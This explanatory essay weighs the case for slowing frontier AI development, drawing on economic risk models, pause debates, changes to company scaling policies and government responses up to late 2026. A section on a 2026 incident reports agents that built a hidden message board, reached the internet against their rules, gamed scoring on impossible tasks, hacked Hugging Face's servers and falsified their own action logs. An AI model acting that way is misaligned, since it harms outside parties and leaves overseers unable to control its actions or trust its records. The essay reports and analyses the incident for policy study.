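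The average American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. In Jones's model, society should keep using the AI until that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction, which is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction would be about one in three. Under the more cautious assumption that income can improve a life only up to a ceiling, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. At an annual risk of 2%, the target ratio is 5, below the current 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

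Longer lives change the result more than higher incomes do. In a second model, society takes a single risk at the start. Under the same cautious assumption about income, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and up to 7.1% even for infinite consumption. If the AI also halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Extra money is worth less to someone who already has plenty, but extra years of life directly offset the danger of dying.

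These limits apply when the choice is between using AI and giving it up. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while research can still make AI safer, so a society that would accept a 29% risk today could prefer to wait five years for a 10% risk.

Clancy studied whether faster science is worthwhile if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses. He estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. If the new dangers could never destroy civilisation, they would have to kill an extra 0.15% of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population, to outweigh the benefits. The forecasts he used, from specialists and superforecasters, are well below that.

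The answer is much less clear when extinction is a possibility. In one version of Clancy's model, faster science is not worth the risk if the specialists' forecasts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are much lower, and if they are right, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but his model leaves out the dangers of AI itself. A more detailed economic model would not settle the matter, because the disagreement is mainly about how likely extinction is and how much the distant future matters.

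### The cost to people now alive

Each person faces a much higher background risk than humanity does, because people die of illness and old age. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when superintelligence should arrive if we consider only the interests of people alive today. He compares going ahead with it to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

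He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

People should accept much less risk if they can wait for AI to become safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is about nine years. But if a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, because too many people would die before waiting made AI much safer.

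The worked example used almost the same starting risk and rate of preparation, but its best delay was 30 years. The difference comes from whose survival counts. If 2.5% of people die each year, as Bostrom assumes, about 53% of those now alive would die during a 30-year wait. Their average remaining life would fall from about 1,120 years to about 680 on his figures, while humanity's chance of survival would rise from 80% to 96% on the figures in the worked example. People who care a great deal about future generations will accept that loss of life for the higher chance of survival, unlike people who care only about those now alive. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced existential risk.

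People alive today also have different interests. The old and the sick would gain the most from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old loses less by waiting. If a medical breakthrough slowed ageing without superintelligence, a longer delay would be better for almost everyone. In the basic model, a person who values the near future more than the distant future should also wait longer. With a 3% annual discount on future years, the recommended delay rises from eight months to more than two and a half years.

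In a more detailed version of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research would speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could experiment on the system itself and use it in their work. Progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months and stay fast for about another year. He therefore suggests developing the system quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before using it widely. He also recommends basing the length of the pause on safety tests, with a quick launch if the system keeps passing and a longer delay if it keeps failing.

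That plan depends on whether people can stop at the last moment, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. It also assumes that researchers can safely contain such a system while they study it. If they can't, a pause at that stage would come too late. Bostrom notes that the leading developer could pause alone only until its competitors caught up, which he expects would take a few months.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations and treating people as if they cared about little except the length and quality of their own lives. He doubts that an ordinary person would agree to even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom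 does not discuss consent.

Bostrom acknowledges that his model covers only people now alive and doesn't justify any particular policy. Häggström regards this as an excuse, because policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget the limits. His objection about consent is stronger, because a patient can refuse surgery but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone. A long delay also affects people who didn't agree to it, although those who died during it would die of existing causes, not ones AI developers had created.

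Another weakness of the arithmetic is that it treats a 90% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 90% of people. On Bostrom's assumptions, either would be acceptable if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because 10% of 1,400 gives an average of 140 years per person, more than the 40 they would otherwise expect. Almost nobody would agree to the second. Jones admits that his model makes the same simplification, and that many people think extinction is worse than each person separately facing the same chance of death.

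### Pauses that go wrong

A delay that looks good in a model could be harmful in practice. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules. If the pause exempted military projects, AI work might shift into secret programmes with less public oversight. A short pause could gradually become permanent, and the authority that enforced it could become oppressive.

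Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these problems are, and the likelihood of each would depend on the type of pause. A national pause would be more likely to push work abroad, while a strictly enforced global one would be more likely to become permanent or oppressive. A short agreement between the leading countries, with a fixed end date and inspectors to check that the largest data centres were idle, would reduce several of the dangers. Bostrom suggests that this might be possible if the United States and China were nearly level.

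His list also includes "overhang", probably the most common technical objection to a pause. If developers stop training large models while chips and methods keep improving, unused capacity builds up. When the pause ends, AI could advance suddenly, without giving people a chance to get used to the systems in between. In the worst case, the pause would last until ordinary computers could run dangerous models, and nobody could control them by then.

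Suppose that AI is ten steps away from a dangerous capability and normally advances one step a year, and that the risk in any year is proportional to the square of the number of steps taken that year. Steady progress over ten years then produces 10 units of risk (10 × 1²). A five-year pause followed by five years at two steps a year reaches the same point at the same time but produces 20 units (5 × 2²). Preparation during the pause would have to halve the risk of every later step to bring the total back to 10. If risk were proportional to speed instead, the total would be 10 units either way, and any useful preparation would reduce it.

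The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a pause that covers only the largest training runs, lets other research continue and ends all at once. It is much weaker if the limits also cover chips and research, or if developers have to resume in small steps with a safety test at each. A pause might also slow the growth of the overhang by reducing demand for AI chips. The pacing Amodei proposes would create less overhang than a complete halt, because developers would keep releasing and studying intermediate models.

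Even if AI development fully caught up after a pause, dangerous AI would not normally arrive earlier than it would have without one. The main loss would be experience with weaker systems, which matters a great deal if people learn about safety mostly by using AI, and much less if they can do the important work in advance.

### What the time is for

How much a delay helps depends on how many people work on safety during it, how much funding they have, what they work on and which systems they can study. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the cases he modelled, even when he gave no weight to future generations. A delay could lose much of its benefit if developers stopped training new models but nobody increased spending on safety.

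Amodei argues that slowing down makes sense now but did not in 2023. In terms of the worked example, his reason is that *k* was close to zero then, when models were too weak to be worth studying, and is high today. He also wants to give the public more time to decide how society should use AI.

Supporters of the 2023 pause can reply that even slow preparation would have been worthwhile. If the transition risk was 20% and the background risk was 0.1% a year, preparation only had to reduce the transition risk at a rate of slightly more than 0.4% a year. Six months without any useful preparation would have added about 0.05% in background risk. Some preparation, such as training inspectors, also takes time, and a government that needs three years to set up an inspectorate can't easily do it in six months later.

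Bostrom's warning about pausing too early is a good argument for Amodei's side. Another is that a pause would have delayed any medical benefits of AI. About 31 million people die in six months, and although AI could not have saved most of them in 2023, even a small fraction would be many people.

McAleese takes a position between these views. He expects alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will know more about the kind of system they need to make safe. But some of the work doesn't depend on the system's design, so researchers can start it early.

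Amodei's reasoning could also justify waiting longer than he wants to. If researchers learn more from the AI models of 2026 than they did from those of 2023, they will probably learn still more from the models of 2028, and in Bostrom's model the fastest progress comes even later. At some point the next AI model will be too dangerous to build just to study it, and developers would have to stop before that point without knowing exactly where it was.

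## Can a society recognise the danger in time?

Developers can't stop short of a danger they haven't recognised, and clear evidence of it may come too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This happens partly because people come to depend on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping it will by then resist control.

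Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several options open, and to prefer many small units to a few large ones that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. This advice assumes that people will still be able to correct a technology later, as they were with CFCs. People cannot correct an irreversible harm, so they have to act before it happens, on weaker evidence.

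Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and precautions taken now cost 1. If people can wait until they are sure and then repair any harm for 5, the average loss from waiting is 0.5, which is less than the precautions cost, so waiting is the better choice. If the harm is irreversible and as bad as losing 100, the average loss from waiting is 10, so they should act now. But nine times out of ten the technology would have been safe anyway, and many people will conclude that the precautions were a waste.

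### Learning by waiting and learning by using

People can also adopt a technology gradually and see what happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but might lead to a disaster. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The disaster would cost each sector using the technology between one and five times its output, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back.

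Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the economy should therefore adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and speed up once people are fairly sure that none is coming. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6% and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%.

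Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their value. The opposite holds if a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the technology produces there. They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. They suggest keeping it out of the most vulnerable sectors until the risk is low enough.

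All this assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms may appear only when the technology is used, in which case people would learn nothing about them by waiting.

Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods but, if harmful, also does damage worth 3 in each. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If using it everywhere in the first period would reveal any harm, and they could then stop, it is worth trying when the chance of harm is below 50%. If they can't undo their first step, caution is worthwhile again. In that case, if the chance of harm is 30% and the chance of noticing it equals the share of places that use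 the technology, they should start with about 58% of places and extend it to the rest if they notice no harm.

People will probably learn about AI's effects both by using it and by testing it. Chatbots may need to be in wide use before their effects on jobs or schooling are clear, but a laboratory can measure how well a model breaks into computers. Researchers can study permanent loss of control only through smaller failures that resemble it.

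### Technology speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely. A larger scale increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad. The firm learns both by scaling up, which it can't reverse, and by waiting, which delays any benefits.

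A regulator can see how far the firm has gone and has some evidence about the danger, but the firm knows at least as much about the danger and perhaps far more. The regulator also doesn't know exactly what the firm wants, only that the firm is at least as willing to gamble as society is, because other people bear some of the harm or the firm would collect an outsized share of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should set an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own evidence. The firm can go more slowly without a penalty, but not faster. The cap rises as the evidence becomes more reassuring and stays the same when the news is bad, but it never falls because nobody can undo what the firm has already done. For example, a regulator might allow a scale of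 10 in the first year, raise the cap to 20 and then 40 after good news, and hold it at 40 after a worrying accident. If the firm's private tests had already gone badly at 20, it could have stopped there.

The cap works because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. If the firm knows nothing extra, it goes up to the cap, and society does as well as if the regulator had been in charge. If the firm stops below the cap, it must have a private reason for caution that society would also accept. The regulator therefore never does worse, on average, than it would by running the technology itself on its own evidence, and no other policy can guarantee a better result.

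Of the policies with this guarantee, a speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A tax on scale might make the firm stop when society would still gain from going further, which would give the regulator a reason to drop the tax. A firm that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may change its plans to take advantage.

In the basic model, waiting only helps people learn how dangerous a technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo then let a bad technology become good as people develop safety methods, vaccines or new laws. They assume that this is no easier, and may be harder, when the technology has reached a larger scale. Waiting now also gives people time to make the technology less dangerous, and scaling up too soon has another drawback, because it can make the danger harder to fix. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but the regulator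 has to allow for possible mitigation when it sets the cap. How much difference this makes depends on how quickly preparation works, which is unknown and also determines how long a delay should be.

The guarantee protects the regulator if it misjudges the firm, but not if it misjudges the technology. A regulator that starts out believing a dangerous technology is almost certainly safe will set the cap too high. The model also has only one firm, whose scale the regulator can see, whereas real regulators face several competitors, some of them abroad.

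In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 call for a pause now seemed premature, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. That is reasonable evidence about ordinary harms but weaker evidence about a disaster that happens only once, as the 8% risk remaining after 20 quiet years shows.

### Setting triggers in advance

A regulator can decide what to do each time new evidence arrives, or set a trigger, which is a rule fixed in advance about what evidence will stop the work. One example is a promise to pause if a model passes a certain test. A trigger needs a measurement that changes before the harm occurs, a threshold that leaves enough time to respond, and someone who must act when a model crosses that threshold.

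Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond. The capability will grow eightfold in that year, so the government has to start responding when it reaches an eighth of the dangerous level. The technology will still look harmless then, and people will be tempted to raise the trigger. If the doubling time falls to three months, the capability will grow sixteenfold in a year, and a trigger set at an eighth will be too late.

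A trigger for action can also measure the wrong thing. The 1899 Hague declaration banned shells that spread poison gas but did not cover gas released from cylinders. Similarly, an AI company can train a model to pass a safety test without making the model safe. Companies can also change triggers they set themselves.

Some proposals try to avoid these problems by limiting the danger directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that outside assessors stop any company from running a monthly risk of existential catastrophe above, for example, 1%. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that regulators would have to set such a ceiling before anyone knows how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

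Gan uses the group's judgements to build a scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet a risk ceiling close to 1%. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even with all of the company's compute. If rivals would overtake the company after a year's delay, it has 30 months in total. It can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. A late pause can't help if the company has already exceeded the ceiling.

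People can use their judgement to respond to dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about. But a warning has to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the work. That person also has to accept a definite loss now to avoid a harm that may never happen.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack that worried Amodei shows how judgement can fail. In May 2026, OpenAI was training agents that were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May and also found that agents had accessed the internet, which was forbidden. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using this message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face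 breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. Three days later they were running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

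Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were wrong about the scorer, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

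Some agents also tampered with the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had disguised one command as another, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for both triggers and human judgement, which depend on accurate records. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week of activity. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

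OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that people would come to see it as an inflection point in AI safety. Others were less alarmed. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, saw nothing fundamentally surprising or scary in it and blamed OpenAI's recklessness. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, told Live Science that people had designed a test that measured success, relaxed the security controls, and underestimated the model.

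Some people dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt. Platformer called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days, and ended up dealing with law enforcement. Lawfare didn't think OpenAI had staged the attack either, but argued that the company's account of it also served as advertising. In July, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the most autonomous AI hacking yet seen. Later, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, he said that in several cases somebody had left systems unsecured.

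Carelessness and dangerous behaviour can both be part of the explanation. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says the monitoring system it used by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time of the break-in, it ran earlier monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. Better procedures would therefore have helped a great deal, but weak security doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many recognised as outside their task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

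OpenAI has since added a rule that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is now the default in these cases, whereas in June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. The rule depends on the monitors detecting the behaviour, and staff could learn to dismiss real alarms after too many false ones.

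### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

How much warning people get also depends on how quickly AI accelerates its own development. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running AI agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Meanwhile, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

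OpenAI published more detailed figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Google DeepMind, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of research tasks that agents complete unaided | Growth of an internal index of AI capability |
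| Result | 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March | Steady growth |
| Remaining limits | 25% success at writing code that serves models | About 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute |

Both reports can be right, because speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up the whole project by the same amount. Suppose a project takes four weeks of coding and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes seven weeks instead of ten, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. If the lab doesn't have enough compute to run more experiments, it may gain even less.

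A trigger based on OpenAI's measure might go off too early, because the measure could rise long before overall progress speeds up. Google DeepMind's index would show an acceleration only after it had begun, which might be too late for a trigger.

Even within one company, explanations for recent AI progress differ. In October, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

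The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take only 18 months. If Google DeepMind's steady trend continues instead, governments may have much longer to respond. They have to choose between these views using mostly figures that the companies select and publish. Outside investigations could help, but The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of a single incident to take weeks or months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in the seven months from March to October.

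## Have AI developers and their governments slowed when asked?

Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners, scientists and employees of AI companies repeatedly asked for slower AI development. The leading companies were competing hard for customers and investors throughout, so their responses are a test of whether rivals will hold back voluntarily.

Anthropic had already tried holding back alone. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed releasing the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic had lost its chance to be first, and its delay had not prevented a race to sell chatbots.

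### The pause that nobody took

None of the leading laboratories agreed to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in an open letter in March 2023. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and no government did. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was complying with the letter, because Altman also criticised it for lacking technical detail and said OpenAI was still building on GPT-4. Companies often go months between large training runs, so an outsider can't easily tell a pause from a normal gap.

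Nobody complied with the letter, so it provides little evidence about the downsides of a pause. It does show that a public request isn't enough to bring one about. Even a company that wanted to stop had no reason to think its rivals would stop too, and no way to check.

### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards each level of AI capability would need. According to PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

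These promises required little of developers at first, because no model was close to the thresholds. Anthropic changed its promise as its models improved. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop or delay | Exception or condition |
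|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | A rival reaching a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards | Only for models that could dramatically speed up research |
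| April 2026 | The same, and it might consider pausing in other cases | No promise to pause in those other cases |

Some smaller changes also made the policy less demanding. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model able to survive and copy itself without help would no longer automatically need stricter safeguards, and it raised the maximum time between full safety assessments from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic gave reasons for each change and also added some new thresholds. But the policy does not firmly bind the company if it can rewrite the rules as a threshold approaches.

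The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy argues that if one developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

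The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, while a report calling the risks unacceptable would attract much less attention if the company carried on. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

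They later came to see the change more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the exceptions had always allowed it to continue. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly halt. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But it writes those reports itself, and outsiders have to review them only in certain cases.

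Later events give some support to the argument about admitting danger. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026 the company said that its newest model did not meet this threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told American regulators it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic might have been slower to report this if it had still been promising to stop.

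At this threshold Anthropic plans to strengthen its security, log all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that every such competitor has made a good case for safety. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, so the first condition will rarely be met. The second condition fits an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

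### From a ban to "pacing"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which went much further than the 2023 letter. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and the American government did not take it up.

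In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down later, which is easier to agree to than slowing down now. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

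Endorsing it didn't oblige either company to do anything. Days earlier, OpenAI, but not Anthropic, had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and most other large technology companies in urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. The two positions are hard to combine, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argued that the government could order a temporary pause almost at once, without waiting for new tools. It could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. They thought preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective, but didn't consider it necessary.

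Accidents slowed AI developers more than letters did that summer. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Kahn (2026) reported in August. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These pauses show that companies can stop quickly when they see a reason to. But both companies were dealing with problems in their own systems, and neither made its pause depend on what its rivals did.

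In September, Amodei proposed a slowdown in three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The limits on pace would need government help, partly because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.

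OpenAI's leaders also said they wanted to go more slowly. Its chief scientist had called for a voluntary slowdown, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On 29 September the company announced a range of products meant to make AI more independent. While Altman was on stage, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

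### What governments required

President Trump resisted calls for new AI safety rules and said AI companies should police themselves. On the same day as OpenAI's announcements, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

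The accord calls for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking systems they shouldn't touch
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the voluntary White House AI safety accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Several of the measures were already in place at the companies that signed, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), so signing required little of them. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

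The federal government can act forcefully against an AI company. In June it made Anthropic cut off access to two models within days of their release. The order restricted who could use the models but did not limit what Anthropic could develop.

American states have regulated AI developers more than the federal government has, but their laws don't limit how fast companies develop AI either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation would equal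 about eight minutes of its revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A company could obey all three laws while doubling the speed of its research. The laws could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because officials would already know more about what each company was doing. Some politicians in Washington want a federal law that would override state AI laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

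### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

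Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Anthropic kept selling the models that were already on the market.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei suggested a law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including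 several senior leaders.

Anthropic continued smaller-scale research on more capable AI, and Amodei expects this work to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had released two new models three weeks before the announcement.

For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up almost half its lead. Moving more than 100 skilled people is also expensive, and harder to reverse than a delay. Less than two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares still rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter,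 or they may have been reacting to something else.

The share sale makes it harder for Anthropic to keep slowing down, because its new public shareholders bought in expecting rapid growth. Its prospectus did warn them that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A six-week delay doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a delay that clearly reduced its revenue. The company plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Around the same time, it is due to decide whether to resume.

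### Whose interests does a slowdown serve?

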